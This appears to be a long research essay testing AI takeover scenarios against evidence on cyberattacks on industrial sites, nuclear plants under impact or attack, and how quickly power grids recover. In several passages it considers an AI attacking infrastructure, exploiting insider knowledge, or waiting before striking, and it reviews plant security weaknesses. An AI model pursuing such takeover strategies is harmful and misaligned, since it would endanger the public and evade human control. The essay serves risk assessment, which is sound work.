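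Stuxnet is the clearest case of a cyberattack causing physical destruction. *The Story of the Secret Cyber Attack on Iran's Nuclear Sites (2025)* attributes it to US and Israeli intelligence and calls it the first known malicious software to destroy equipment. It destroyed centrifuges, which are fast-spinning machines for enriching uranium. Enough were destroyed to be a large loss for Iran, but they were all at one site, and no city lost power.

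The attacks on Ukraine's grid in 2015 and 2016 cut off electricity to the public, but Lennart Maschmeyer, who studies cyber conflict, told the news site The Markup that the outages had little economic or psychological effect, even though the press treated them as a rehearsal for an attack on the United States. Lviv's residents went without heating for much longer than Ukrainians had gone without electricity in those outages.

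Criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline's business computers, and the company itself then stopped the pipeline, so START's definitions would make this a cyber-operational incident. Motorists still ran short of petrol, and the case is often cited as proof that hackers can turn off a country's fuel. Hardly anyone outside the Saudi plant noticed the attack there, but US prosecutors later said that it could have damaged the plant and injured people nearby.

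### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, attackers struck more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms and a combined heat and power plant that serves almost half a million customers. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026), the first account from the national cybersecurity response team, compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction. The grid operator lost contact with the wind and solar farms and could no longer control them remotely, but they kept producing electricity. At the heat plant, security software blocked the attack and the heating stayed on.

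The attack could not have caused a national blackout even if every farm had stopped. Ginter and colleagues report that CERT Polska concluded the sites' combined output was too small to affect the Polish grid.

The first account was incomplete. In August 2026, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed an attack on a second, smaller plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 people. There the attackers did shut down physical equipment, a steam turbine and a water treatment system, and the plant briefly could not generate electricity and heat together. The operators responded quickly enough that nobody lost heating.

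Ginter and colleagues left the attack in Poland out of their 57 incidents, classing it as a near miss because power and heat kept flowing. A stopped turbine would probably have met their criteria, but they published in March, before anyone outside the investigation knew that one had stopped. That detail took over seven months to become public, even though the attack is one of the most closely studied in Europe, so similar details are probably missing from accounts of many other attacks.

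### Water and power in July 2026

In late July 2026, attackers hit more than 30 water systems in Minnesota. *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town’s water plant* (Stengle and Tucker, 2026) reported that the treatment plant in Braham, a city of about 1,700 people, went offline, leaving the city with only the water in its tower for a few hours. Workers restored the flow by taking manual control of the pump, which took a couple of hours according to *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026).

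Other places had milder trouble. Plymouth, with about 80,000 people, restored communications with its water equipment by Tuesday afternoon, and its crews kept the system running in the meantime. Maple Plain briefly declared a state of emergency but told residents that water and wastewater services were fully operational (City of Maple Plain, 2026).

The attacks extended beyond Minnesota. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Several states report cyberattacks as spy agencies suspect Iran is targeting water* (2026) describes incidents in at least seven states, with lost water pressure, flooding, boil-water notices, and utilities that had to run equipment by hand for an extended period. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States* adds that officials found no evidence of unsafe drinking water. In late August the US cybersecurity agency,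 CISA, gave the first national figure. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) reports that attackers had targeted more than 100 systems in at least 12 states, without causing significant disruption.

The large figures count systems that were targeted, not only those that lost service. Minnesota's technology agency told Stengle and Tucker that it counted a system as affected once investigators confirmed malicious activity, whether or not customers lost any water. CISA's hundred systems are also targets, and they make up less than 0.1% of the roughly 151,000 water plants in the United States. Even so, the chief executive of Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, told McLaughlin that he could not recall so many targets suffering operational effects at once.

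US intelligence officials suspected Iran, which was at war with the United States, but their agencies had not reached a firm conclusion. The EPA, which oversees US drinking water, had already warned that Iran-linked attackers had forced some utilities to switch temporarily to manual operation.

A British power plant also went offline that month, for four days, and Iran was again suspected. *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the attack had no noticeable effect on the national supply. The energy minister called the plant a "small-scale energy generator". A former adviser to the British intelligence agency GCHQ said that four days could be a quick recovery, depending on how bad the attack was.

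### What kept the effects small

Staff at the plants in Braham and Plymouth and at the smaller Polish heat plant kept the equipment running or restarted it without waiting for investigators to find out what had happened. Even a skilled attacker cannot easily prevent this remotely, and because each plant has its own operators, many plants can recover at the same time. This protection is weaker if plants have too few staff or the staff no longer know how to work without computers.

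According to Ginter and colleagues, a cyberattack in 2025 disabled Russia's system for tracking animal products. Some meat plants switched to paper certificates. Others had automated so much that they had no manual method left, and they stopped processing for the several days the attack lasted.

Storage helped as well. Braham's water tower held enough water for the few hours the town needed. But a tower runs dry if the pumps stay off, so storage only delays the effect of an attack. A power grid has far less storage, although other generators can replace a small one almost at once, which is why the loss of the British plant had hardly any noticeable effect. The British and Polish attacks therefore provide very little evidence about what would happen if attackers stopped several of a country's largest power stations.

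Experts disagree about how far an attack on water utilities could spread. One security executive quoted by SecureWorld thinks the variety of local water systems keeps a successful attack on one from becoming a broad public threat. Joshua Corman of the Institute for Security and Technology, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, points out that the victims all used the same equipment, so the problem should in theory exist in all 50 states. Both points are sound, since shared equipment makes it easier to attack many utilities, but one town's water does not depend on another town's pumps. Attacks on many utilities would therefore cause separate local emergencies, whereas a failure in one part of a power grid can spread to others without further attacks.

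Replacing ruined electronics could take much longer than restarting a stopped pump. Many industrial sites use control devices that the manufacturer no longer sells, and they keep only a few spares. Ginter and colleagues warn that a site that lost most of its devices of one kind might need weeks or months to install and test a modern substitute. The attack in Poland ruined devices at dozens of sites, so the concern is realistic, but the electricity kept flowing while operators dealt with the damage.

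Some of the longest stoppages so far involved no known damage to machinery. A 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover shut its British factories for more than a month. Ginter and colleagues put the cost to the British economy at $2.5 billion, among the highest for any industrial cyberattack but only a fortieth of the loss in GovAI's grid scenario. The same year, ransomware disabled check-in software made by Collins Aerospace and disrupted flights at some airports for up to 16 days. Losing business computers apparently disrupts a modern company more than losing automatic pump control disrupts a small town, where workers can run the pump by hand.

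### Doubtful cases

Some of the most famous cases of physical damage attributed to cyberattacks may not have been cyberattacks. In December 2014, the German government's cybersecurity office reported that hackers had damaged a blast furnace at an unnamed steel mill. *Wired* and *Popular Science*, whose headlines the blog flyingpenguin collected, both reported that this was only the second cyberattack to cause physical damage, after Stuxnet. No independent evidence of the attack has come out since.

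The industrial security specialist Sinclair Koelemij reviewed this case in 2025 along with two others, a 1982 explosion on a Soviet gas pipeline and a 2008 blast on the Baku–Tbilisi–Ceyhan oil pipeline. Koelemij found the evidence for a cyberattack dubious in all three, and concluded that Stuxnet was still the only fully documented case of hackers making hardware fail. Joe Weiss, an engineer who keeps a database of control system incidents, replied in the trade magazine Control. Weiss agreed about the three cases, which the database lists as "cause unknown", and that ransomware attacks are not attacks on control systems. Many of Waterfall's 57 incidents would not count if ransomware were excluded.

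But Weiss thinks Koelemij overlooked many real attacks. In 2000, an attacker in Maroochy Shire, Australia, released more than 250,000 gallons of raw sewage and later went to prison. In 2014, a former employee did more than $1 million of damage to a paper mill and its operations. Weiss also lists the Ukrainian blackouts and the 2024 water overflows at two Texas facilities. He had made a similar complaint in 2022, when Control's *Cyberattacks causing kinetic damage are neither new nor uncommon* disputed a BBC article that called physical damage by hackers extremely rare. The BBC article followed a fire at an Iranian steel mill for which a hacking group claimed responsibility.

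Much of this disagreement is about definitions. Koelemij counts cases in which hackers broke machinery, while Weiss also includes blackouts, spills and a government building that became too warm. Weiss's list even includes carmakers that rigged the emission controls in their own cars, which few people would call a cyberattack. His broader definition makes sense for a sewage spill, which does harm even if no pump is damaged. Koelemij's is more useful for judging how long a blackout might last, since operators can often switch undamaged equipment back on within hours.

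Weiss's list also has at least one weak entry, a pump that burned out at a small Midwestern water district in 2011 after someone had connected to the control system from Russia. A state intelligence centre initially reported this as an attack. The Department of Homeland Security and the FBI found no evidence of an intrusion, and a contractor explained that he had connected at the district's request while on holiday in Russia. Weiss is probably right that some attacks go unrecognised because few plants have the tools or training to detect them, but without these it is also easy to mistake an ordinary breakdown for an attack.

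Several of the better-documented attackers were insiders. The man convicted over the paper mill had been its systems administrator, and Weiss's list includes two other former workers, one at a rural water district and one at a poultry plant. START found that disgruntled current or former employees were behind many of the transport attacks by non-state attackers. Knowing a particular plant seems to help greatly in disrupting it. A hostile AI breaking in from outside would have to acquire that knowledge, but an AI that ran the plant, as in MIRI's scenario, would already have it.

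### Too difficult, or deliberately held back?

Maschmeyer asks why there haven't yet been damaging cyberattacks, since they are supposed to be cheaper and less risky than other kinds of warfare. Large physical effects may be hard to achieve, or the states best able to achieve them may have chosen not to.

Ukraine is the best place to look for evidence that long blackouts are hard to cause by cyberattack. Russia has bombed Ukrainian power stations since 2022, so concern for civilians' electricity can hardly explain why its hackers have not caused longer blackouts. They have kept trying. *An overview of cyber attacks on critical cyber-physical systems and government infrastructures* (Tovkun, Semerenska and Adamov, 2026) analyses 22 attacks on Ukraine over a decade, and energy was the most frequent target, with seven. The attack in Poland is similar evidence, because the attackers wanted to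 cut off people's heat in midwinter and failed.

This evidence is limited because a country that can hit a substation with a missile has less reason to use a cyberweapon on it. Ukraine's engineers have also had years of practice at restoring power, so the same attack might do more harm elsewhere.

There is also good evidence that some attackers are holding back. US officials have warned for years about Volt Typhoon, a hacking group they link to China. McLaughlin reports that the group has hidden inside American critical infrastructure and kept its access for possible use in a conflict, such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. If so, the public record of attacks leaves out what may be the most capable attackers, because they have not yet attacked.

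Ginter and colleagues give an economic reason for governments to hold back their best cyberweapons. Once attackers use an advanced tool, defenders study it and fix the weakness it relied on, so it quickly loses its value. A sensible government will therefore use the least valuable tool that does the job. Waterfall profits if customers believe this, but the reasoning is sound. They also list an American military cyberattack in 2025 that stopped Iran from launching surface-to-air missiles while US aircraft were on their way to bomb its nuclear sites. Stuxnet had a clear military purpose too, so the United States seems willing to use powerful cyberweapons when it has a specific reason to.

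Volt Typhoon's reported access shows only that the group can get in. To cause a long blackout, the attackers would also have to stop equipment at many sites and keep operators from restarting it. China cannot fully test this ability without attacking a real grid and revealing itself, so even its own planners may not know whether such an attack would work.

A rough calculation shows that the absence of a catastrophe proves little. Even if all 23 of START's cyber-physical incidents had been attempts to black out a large region for weeks, a true success rate of 12% would still produce 23 failures about 5% of the time. But most of those attackers were surely attempting something smaller. If only four had tried to cause such a blackout, even a success rate of 50% would produce four failures about 6% of the time.

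The record is much better evidence about ordinary attacks than about those by very capable attackers. Criminals, hacktivists and some state hackers have disrupted many industrial sites, and operators have usually restored essential services within hours or days, so a scenario in which any successful intrusion cuts off a city's services for months is overstated. It is realistic for a very capable attacker to damage equipment at a single site it has studied closely, as happened with Stuxnet. Takeover scenarios often need an attack that seriously damages many large sites at once and leaves operators unable to recover, which nobody has publicly demonstrated.

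If major attacks have been rare mostly because they are difficult, even an AI that wrote excellent software would still have to deal with manual controls, stored water and spare generators. If they have been rare more because governments have held back, the record is less reassuring. An AI seeking control might not share governments' reasons for restraint, since it would have no cities to lose in a retaliatory strike. It might still wait, as the AI in *AI 2027* does, so years without a major attack would not show whether an AI was harmless, incapable or waiting.

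## What is known about nuclear plants under impact and attack

In one AI takeover scenario, an AI causes mass death by attacking nuclear power stations. It might crash aircraft into them, interfere with their computers, or cut off the electricity that keeps their fuel cool. A power reactor cannot explode like a nuclear weapon, so these attacks could kill people far away only if the fuel overheated, a large amount of radioactive material escaped, and people received a harmful dose.

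### A fighter jet and a concrete block

On 19 April 1988, engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, drove an F-4 Phantom fighter jet into a block of reinforced concrete at about 480 miles per hour. The test was not meant to show whether a reactor building would survive an airliner, though people often share the film as proof that it would.

In the test described in *Full-scale aircraft impact test for evaluation of impact forces*, four struts held the jet on a rocket-sled track, and two stages of rockets propelled it. The target block was almost rigid and floated on air bearings so that the crash could push it backwards. Instruments recorded the movement of the block, the fuselage and the engines. Since force equals mass times acceleration, the engineers could use the block's recoil to measure how hard the aircraft was pushing at each moment.

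Engineers need to know the force of an aircraft's impact to calculate how a building would respond to a crash. Earlier studies had estimated this force from the aircraft's speed and the distribution of its mass and strength, and a 1988 rocket-sled test let engineers check those estimates against a real crash. The main result, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Footage of 1988 rocket-sled test*, was that most of the force came from the engines.

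Sandia says the test was not meant to show whether any particular type of concrete structure would survive. The block was solid and 3.66 metres thick, whereas a containment is a hollow building that would bend and vibrate differently. The fighter was also much lighter than a large airliner, and it carried water instead of fuel, so the test left out fire. The test helps engineers predict what a crash would do to a containment, but they still have to calculate this for each combination of building and aircraft.

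### Studies that outsiders cannot check

The US nuclear industry published the conclusions of such a calculation in December 2002. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's policy organisation, had asked the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a non-profit research body, to study a crash by a large airliner, and the US Department of Energy paid for the work. Kerekes' *NEI news release and EPRI analysis* (2002) reports the main finding that no part of the aircraft or its fuel would enter the containment, although the impact would crush and chip some concrete. The study also found that the structures holding used fuel would not release radioactivity.

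NEI's president added that such a crash would clearly do "great damage to a plant's ability to generate electricity". So by the industry's own account, an attacker could disable a plant without harming the public through radiation.

The study deserves to be taken seriously because two specialist engineering firms did the modelling, outside experts reviewed the work as it progressed, and the modelling used assumptions that made the crash more severe. But according to its summary, the industry was already confident and "the purpose of this study is to validate that confidence". NEI withheld the full analysis for security reasons, so independent engineers could not test the assumptions or repeat the calculations.

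The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates US plants, did its own studies with experts from government laboratories. Its *Frequently Asked Questions About Security Assessments at Nuclear Power Plants* reports that these studies confirmed the plants were robust, though the NRC too withheld the details. If an attack released radioactive material, the NRC expected there would be time to carry out emergency plans for the surrounding area. The NRC also found that plants differed enough to justify studying each site separately. This is a reason for caution about NEI's general conclusion, since EPRI had modelled only representative buildings.

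The National Research Council's *Safety and Security of Commercial Spent Nuclear Fuel Storage* (2006) records public complaints about the lack of information, to which the regulator's staff replied that the public had no "need to know". The committee agreed that information useful to terrorists should stay secret, but it also found that secrecy had made the research worse. Sandia was analysing aircraft impacts for the regulator while EPRI did so for the industry, and classification rules kept EPRI from seeing physical test results that would have helped it check its models.

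Some experts who had seen classified evidence were less reassured than the industry. Nineteen members of the US National Academy of Engineering published an optimistic article in *Science* in 2002. The physicist Richard Garwin, a fellow member and a strong supporter of nuclear power, replied in *Comment by Richard L. Garwin on the 20 September 2002 SCIENCE article* (2002) that a National Academies panel on which he had worked was "unable to come to such comforting conclusions". He explained that the panel thought a large enough attack could have severe consequences, depending heavily on the plant's design. Garwin did agree with the article that attacks on fuel shipping casks were unlikely to cause many deaths.

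The published conclusions suggest that a single airliner is unlikely to breach a typical US containment, but they don't prove that every containment in the world would survive every aircraft. Still, one containment failure would fall far short of causing global mass death, which would require large releases from a great many plants.

### What new American designs must show

Most reactors now operating in the United States date from before anyone analysed a deliberate crash by a large airliner. In 2009, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Consideration of Aircraft Impacts for New Nuclear Power Reactors* (2009) required designers of new ones to do so. A designer has to show, with less reliance on action by the plant's staff, that after a crash:

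- the reactor core stays cooled or the containment stays intact, and
- the used fuel stays cooled or its storage pool stays intact.

Under the rule, a design can pass with a damaged containment if the core is still being cooled, because fuel that stays cool keeps most of its radioactive material inside it. It can also pass if cooling fails but the containment holds.

The NRC did not apply the rule to existing reactors. In 2002 it had already ordered their owners to plan for large fires and explosions from any cause, including an aircraft crash, and it considered that protection adequate. Critics of nuclear power wanted existing plants to add physical barriers. In *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*, a report for the US Congress, Holt and Andrews (2012) described both sides of this dispute and noted that analyses differed on how much damage a crash would do.

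In April 2026, following a presidential order to cut regulation, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Sunset Rule* (2026) gave the 2009 rule a conditional end date. The requirements stay in force until at least 8 April 2027, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Moves to (Again) Sunset Aircraft Impact Assessment Rule* (2026). Before they expire, the NRC must ask the public about their costs and benefits. It can then extend them by up to five years, according to Nuclear News' *NRC moves forward with sunset of aircraft impact assessment rule* (2026).

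The NRC argues that the 2009 rule was always an extra margin of safety, that other regulations cover fires and explosions from a crash, and that stronger cockpit doors and airport security have made a hijacking less likely. It also doubts that the benefit justifies the cost. Objectors replied that those other regulations deal mostly with the response after a crash, whereas the 2009 rule makes designers consider a crash before anything is built. The NRC partly accepted this, agreeing that the two sets of rules have slightly different aims. The objectors seem to have the stronger argument on this point, since changing a drawing usually costs less than changing a finished reactor. But plants already operating will keep their existing analyses in their licensing documents, so the change mostly affects future reactors.

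### Fuel stays hot after a reactor stops

A strong containment does not settle whether a plant is safe, because it does nothing to remove the decay heat. How urgent the cooling is depends on how long ago the reactor stopped. A textbook approximation for the decay heat, as a share of the reactor's full power, is

*P*/*P*₀ ≈ 0.066 × [*t*^(−0.2) − (*t* + *T*)^(−0.2)]

where *t* is the number of seconds since shutdown and *T* is how many seconds the reactor ran beforehand. For a large reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat and has run for a year, it gives roughly these values:

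| Time since shutdown | Share of full power | Heat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 6.4% | 190 megawatts |
| 1 hour | 1.1% | 32 megawatts |
| 1 day | 0.5% | 14 megawatts |
| 1 month | 0.14% | 4 megawatts |
| 1 year | 0.03% | 0.8 megawatts |

At half a per cent of full power, a shut-down reactor still produces 14 megawatts of heat, enough to boil away more than 400 tonnes of water a day. If nobody replaces the water, the fuel eventually melts. Hot fuel can also produce steam and hydrogen, which raise the pressure inside the containment, so a building that would survive an impact from outside may still leak under pressure from inside.

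### Fukushima

In March 2011, an earthquake cut off outside electricity to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and the reactors that were running shut down automatically, as designed. Less than an hour later, a tsunami flooded the site and disabled most of the backup power. Without enough cooling, the fuel in three reactors melted, and hydrogen explosions wrecked parts of the buildings. According to Holt and Andrews, the accident demonstrated that containments "cannot completely block radioactive releases under the most severe circumstances".

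The earthquake and tsunami left more than 18,000 people dead or missing across Japan, nearly all of whom would have died even if the Fukushima plant had never existed. Accounts of Fukushima often mix this toll with other, very different figures.

The number of evacuees from Fukushima prefecture peaked at about 165,000 in 2012. That figure includes people who left without an official order and some who had lost their homes to the tsunami. Many stayed away for years, and some never went back.

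Japanese authorities also count more than 2,300 "disaster-related" deaths in Fukushima prefecture. These people, many of them elderly, died later from causes such as interrupted medical care, exhaustion and the strain of living in shelters. The evacuation caused a large share of these deaths, but radiation did not.

The death toll attributed to radiation is much lower. In 2018, the Japanese government accepted, for the purpose of compensation, that radiation had caused one plant worker's death from lung cancer. The UN's radiation committee, UNSCEAR, concluded in its 2020 report, published in 2021, that no documented harm to the health of Fukushima residents could be directly attributed to radiation from the accident. It also thought a future rise in cancer was unlikely to be detectable. Screening found many thyroid cancers in children, but UNSCEAR attributed this to very sensitive scans that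 pick up cases doctors would otherwise have missed.

An increase in cancer that is "not discernible" could still include a small number of extra cases, because cancer is so common that statistics could not reveal them. Japan was fortunate that winds carried much of the release out over the Pacific, and it had a working government that could move people and test food. A country already in chaos might do neither, so its people would receive higher doses, though fewer of them would die from a hurried evacuation. Fukushima is a good guide to how cooling can fail at several reactors on one site, but a less reliable one to how many people would die if nobody could respond.

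### Computers, guards and safety systems

The public record contains several computer incidents at nuclear sites, and none of them caused a release of radiation. In 2003, a computer worm spread to a network at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and disabled a display of safety information for nearly five hours. The reactor was already offline, and the worm had not been written to attack it. In 2008, the Hatch plant in Georgia shut down automatically after an engineer updated software on a computer in its business network. The shutdown was unintended, but the safety system responded as it would have to a real problem.

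Other cases involved spying or theft. Hackers stole and published documents from South Korea's nuclear operator in 2014. In 2019, India's operator confirmed that malware had infected an administrative computer at the Kudankulam plant, but said that plant systems were unaffected. Operators have an interest in saying so, and the record of attacks on industry is incomplete. Still, a serious radiation release would be extremely hard to hide, because monitoring stations in other countries would detect it.

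Regulators try to keep an intrusion into office computers from endangering the reactor. Since 2009, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has required nuclear plants to have cybersecurity plans covering computers involved in safety, security and emergency response. Plants isolate the most important of these from the internet and from office networks. The International Atomic Energy Agency advises operators to group systems by their importance to safety and give the most important ones the strongest protection. Many safety systems also work independently of the equipment that runs the plant day to day, and older ones may contain no software.

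Separation from outside networks makes an attack harder but not impossible. Stuxnet damaged centrifuges at a site with no ordinary internet connection, though that site was an enrichment plant, which has no reactor core to cool. A smaller effect, such as an unplanned shutdown, is more plausible. Shutting down a large power station would be expensive and could strain the grid, but shutdown is the state the plant's safety systems are designed to reach.

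An AI could also try to use people to attack a plant. US plants test their guards with mock assaults, and Holt and Andrews report that the NRC carried out 136 of these inspections up to 2010, typically with three attacks in each. Ten attacks, or about 2.5% of the total, simulated enough damage to show that protection was inadequate. Results were much worse in the 1990s, when 27 of the 57 plants tested failed, according to Edwin Lyman, who works on nuclear safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (2026). He says that about 5% to 10% of plants still fail each year.

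Lyman argues that the NRC is now undoing much of this progress. In April 2026, the agency decided to stop running the mock assaults by 2028 and instead observe exercises run by the plants' owners. It has also cut resources for routine physical and cybersecurity inspections, in some cases by more than half. Lyman is a longstanding critic of the agency, but his concern about owners testing themselves is reasonable. Past test results will be less useful for judging a future AI threat if the protection they measured gets weaker.

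### Nuclear sites in the war in Ukraine

The Zaporizhzhia plant in southern Ukraine is the clearest example of a nuclear plant surviving years of war. It has six reactors and the largest generating capacity of any nuclear plant in Europe. Russian forces seized it in March 2022, and it has produced no electricity for the grid since that September. IAEA staff have lived on the site for most of the occupation.

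In April 2024, drones struck the plant, and IAEA inspectors found superficial scorching on the dome of one reactor. The agency said the damage had not compromised nuclear safety, though it condemned the attack as a serious escalation. A small drone carries much less force than an airliner, so the attack was a weak test of the containment.

Losing outside power has been a more persistent problem. On 23 September 2025, the plant lost all its outside power for the tenth time in the war, and restoring a connection took a month. Emergency diesel generators ran the cooling pumps in the meantime. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said there was no immediate danger as long as the generators kept working, but that the situation was clearly not sustainable.

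The fuel's age made that month much less dangerous than it could have been. By the formula above, a reactor core gives off about a fiftieth as much heat after three years as it does after one day. The staff therefore had much longer to deal with a problem than the staff at Fukushima, where the reactors had been running less than an hour before the tsunami. Zaporizhzhia shows that people can keep a plant safe through a month without the grid, but it doesn't show how well many recently running reactors would cope if they all lost power together. That would depend on fuel deliveries, staff, and how long the grid took to return.

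On 14 February 2025, a drone hit the New Safe Confinement at Chernobyl, in northern Ukraine, a huge steel arch over the ruins of the reactor that exploded in 1986. The drone made a hole in the arch and started fires that smouldered in the roof for weeks. The arch is an outer shelter that keeps out the weather, holds in radioactive dust and allows workers to dismantle what is inside, but it was never designed as the containment of a working reactor.

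In December 2025, the IAEA reported that the arch over Chernobyl's destroyed reactor had lost its main safety functions after a drone strike, including its ability to confine radioactive material. Its inspectors found no permanent damage to the supporting structure or the monitoring systems, and they called for a full repair. Radiation levels outside had stayed normal, but the damage still matters because the arch was built to cover an older shelter that is ageing and not expected to last. The strike is not evidence that a drone can breach a reactor containment.

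### From a regional disaster to a global one

Chernobyl is the worst nuclear power accident so far, and its reactor had no containment of the kind described here. Garwin counted just over 30 identifiable deaths, and he and the physicist Georges Charpak estimated that the radiation would probably cause another 24,000 cancer deaths. In 2005, a group of UN agencies and governments estimated up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the most exposed people. The estimates differ partly because they cover different populations and because nobody can directly measure the effect of very small doses.

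Even the higher figure is about 3 people in every million alive today. Suppose an AI somehow caused an accident as deadly as that at every one of the world's 400 or so operating power reactors. The total would be

400 × 24,000 = 9.6 million deaths

or about 0.12% of a world population of 8.2 billion. That would be one of the worst disasters in history, and it would leave more than 99.8% of people alive. If doses were ten times as harmful because nobody could evacuate or find clean food, the total would be 96 million, which is still only a little over 1%.

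This rough calculation leaves out deaths from panic, poverty and the loss of electricity, and it ignores differences in reactor size and stored fuel. But it assumes that attacks succeed completely at every plant on Earth, despite their different designs and operators, and only about thirty countries have power reactors. A severe accident that empties towns and makes farmland unusable for years is realistic, since it has happened twice. For radiation from power stations to kill most of humanity, something hundreds of times worse than Chernobyl would have to happen at every reactor in the world.

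## How long power grids take to recover

Whole national grids have collapsed many times, and engineers have nearly always restarted them. This has taken from a few hours to most of a year, depending mainly on how much equipment they had to replace. Takeover scenarios, by contrast, often assume that a single grid failure causes a permanent blackout in which society collapses.

### Restarting a dead grid

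A black start begins with the few power stations that can start without outside electricity, often hydroelectric dams, or gas turbines with a battery or diesel generator attached. Operators use these to energise power lines leading to other stations, which can then start too.

Operators reconnect customers one block at a time, letting the frequency settle before they connect the next. Supply has to match demand on any grid, but a small one can absorb much less of a mismatch. A suburb whose demand is negligible on a full national grid might use a tenth of what a few newly started stations can produce. Operators can't leave all the customers until the end, because generators need somewhere to send their power.

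By this stage a country usually has several separate areas with power, which engineers call islands. Operators match the voltage and frequency of neighbouring islands and then join them, until one grid covers the country again. If a neighbouring country still has power, operators can also import some and restore the grid inwards from the border.

All this takes hours, partly because large coal and gas stations have to heat up and nuclear stations take even longer, but it doesn't require manufacturing anything.

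### Recovery times in past blackouts

| Blackout | People who lost power | Half back | Nearly all back | Destroyed equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North-eastern US and Ontario, August 2003 | About 50 million | By the next morning | Up to four days in parts of the US | Very little |
| Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria, September 2017 | About 3.3 million | About three months | About 11 months | Lines, poles and substations across the island |
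| Texas, February 2021 | More than 4.5 million | Not reported | Up to four days | Little; power stations froze or ran short of gas |
| Chile, February 2025 | More than 90% of about 19 million | About seven hours | About nine hours for 90% of consumption | None reported |
| Spain and Portugal, April 2025 | More than 50 million | Ten and a half hours in Spain | 12 hours in Portugal, 18 and a half in Spain | None reported |
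| Cuba, March 2026 | About 10 million | Not reported | About 29 hours | None reported; fuel ran short |
| Ukraine under bombardment, since October 2022 | Most of the country at times | About two days after one of the worst attacks | Not for long during the heaviest bombing | Power stations and transformers, repeatedly |

The collapse in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 is the best documented of the recent cases. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. The panel's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) describes the collapse as Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first ever caused by excessive voltage. According to Power Magazine's summary of the findings, *Anatomy of a Blackout*, rising voltage in Spain made some generators disconnect, which raised the voltage further and made others disconnect. Within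 about 90 seconds the whole peninsula had lost power. The automatic defences worked as intended, but their designers had prepared mainly for a shortage of power.

Red Eléctrica, which runs Spain's transmission grid, energised the first substation ten minutes after the collapse, using power from France (Red Eléctrica, 2025). *Blackout and System Restoration on the Iberian Peninsula* (Linnert, Burlakin and colleagues, 2025) puts the French contribution at up to 2 gigawatts and Morocco's at 0.9. Spain's gas plants increased their output from about 5 gigawatts before the blackout to about 12. Operators were meeting about 51% of Spain's demand by 23:00 and 99.95% by 07:00 the next morning. Some accounts give Spain's recovery time as 16 hours because the whole transmission grid was live again by about 04:00, but some customers had to wait longer for their local networks.

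In several Spanish regions, operators tried and failed to build up a working grid from local power stations, so they brought in electricity from neighbouring areas instead. heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* reports that some of the stations intended for a black start did not start. No one had experience of carrying out a real black start either. That evening the prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, said Red Eléctrica could not predict exactly when service would return to normal because the Spanish system had never fallen to zero before, according to a statement from his office, La Moncloa (2025). Spain still recovered in under a day. The panel wants realistic black-start tests every three years, which should reduce the need to improvise in the next recovery.

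Four Spanish reactors were running when the Iberian grid collapsed, so their fuel was giving off far more heat than the fuel at Zaporizhzhia, which had cooled for years. All four shut down safely, and emergency generators ran their cooling systems. The generators were needed only for hours, so this is little evidence of how they would perform in a blackout lasting weeks.

Chile's blackout began on 25 February 2025 at 15:16. The official failure study, *Estudio para análisis de falla EAF 089/2025* (2025), found that a protection system had disconnected a major transmission line although nothing was wrong with the line. This split the country's main grid in two. The southern half collapsed in about five seconds and the northern half in about four minutes.

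About half of those affected by Chile's blackout had power again after just over seven hours, though El Venezolano News described the service as unstable. By midnight, consumption had recovered to 90%, according to a statement by the grid coordinator reported in Primicias' *Chile vuelve a la normalidad tras el apagón masivo*. The next day, Newsday (2025) reported that 220,000 people still had no power. Chile's grid has only weak links to its neighbours, so help from abroad speeds up a recovery but isn't essential.

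Some of the economic loss was temporary too. *Zero Energy Day* (Gonzales, Ito and Reguant, 2026) used card payments to measure the blackout's effect on Chile's economy. Transactions fell by about 35% on the day, but people made up nearly half of the lost spending over the next four days. Customers mostly postponed buying durable goods, while businesses selling perishable goods or time-sensitive services recovered less. This pattern would probably not hold for a blackout of several weeks, since people can put off buying a washing machine for that long but not food.

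Cuba's grid is in much worse condition than Spain's or Chile's. Gonzales and colleagues report that fuel shortages caused a nationwide blackout there in March 2026, leaving about ten million people without power for about 29 hours. So even a poor country with too little fuel restarted its grid in little more than a day. But restarting the grid did not end the shortage, and many customers can still face regular power cuts after a grid is working again.

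The 2003 North American blackout shut down more than 500 generating units at 265 power stations, according to the joint US–Canadian task force that investigated it. Very few suffered damage, because protective equipment had disconnected them in time. Most customers had power again within two days, though parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week while large stations returned to service.

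### How close Texas came to a longer blackout

The Texas outages of February 2021 are a good reason to doubt that an undamaged grid always recovers within a day or two, as these grids did. Extreme cold froze power stations and disrupted the gas supply that many of them depended on. FERC, the US energy regulator, investigated with NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids. Their report, *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021), found that an average of 34,000 megawatts of generation was out of action for over two consecutive days, equal to nearly half the state's record winter peak demand.

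The state's grid operator, ERCOT, ordered local utilities to cut off up to 20,000 megawatts of customer demand so that the remaining power stations could meet the rest. It was the largest such cut in US history. According to slides reposted by Des (2021), ERCOT's chief executive told state senators that the utilities could do little to rotate the outages because so much generation was missing. Some households therefore had no power for days while others hardly noticed.

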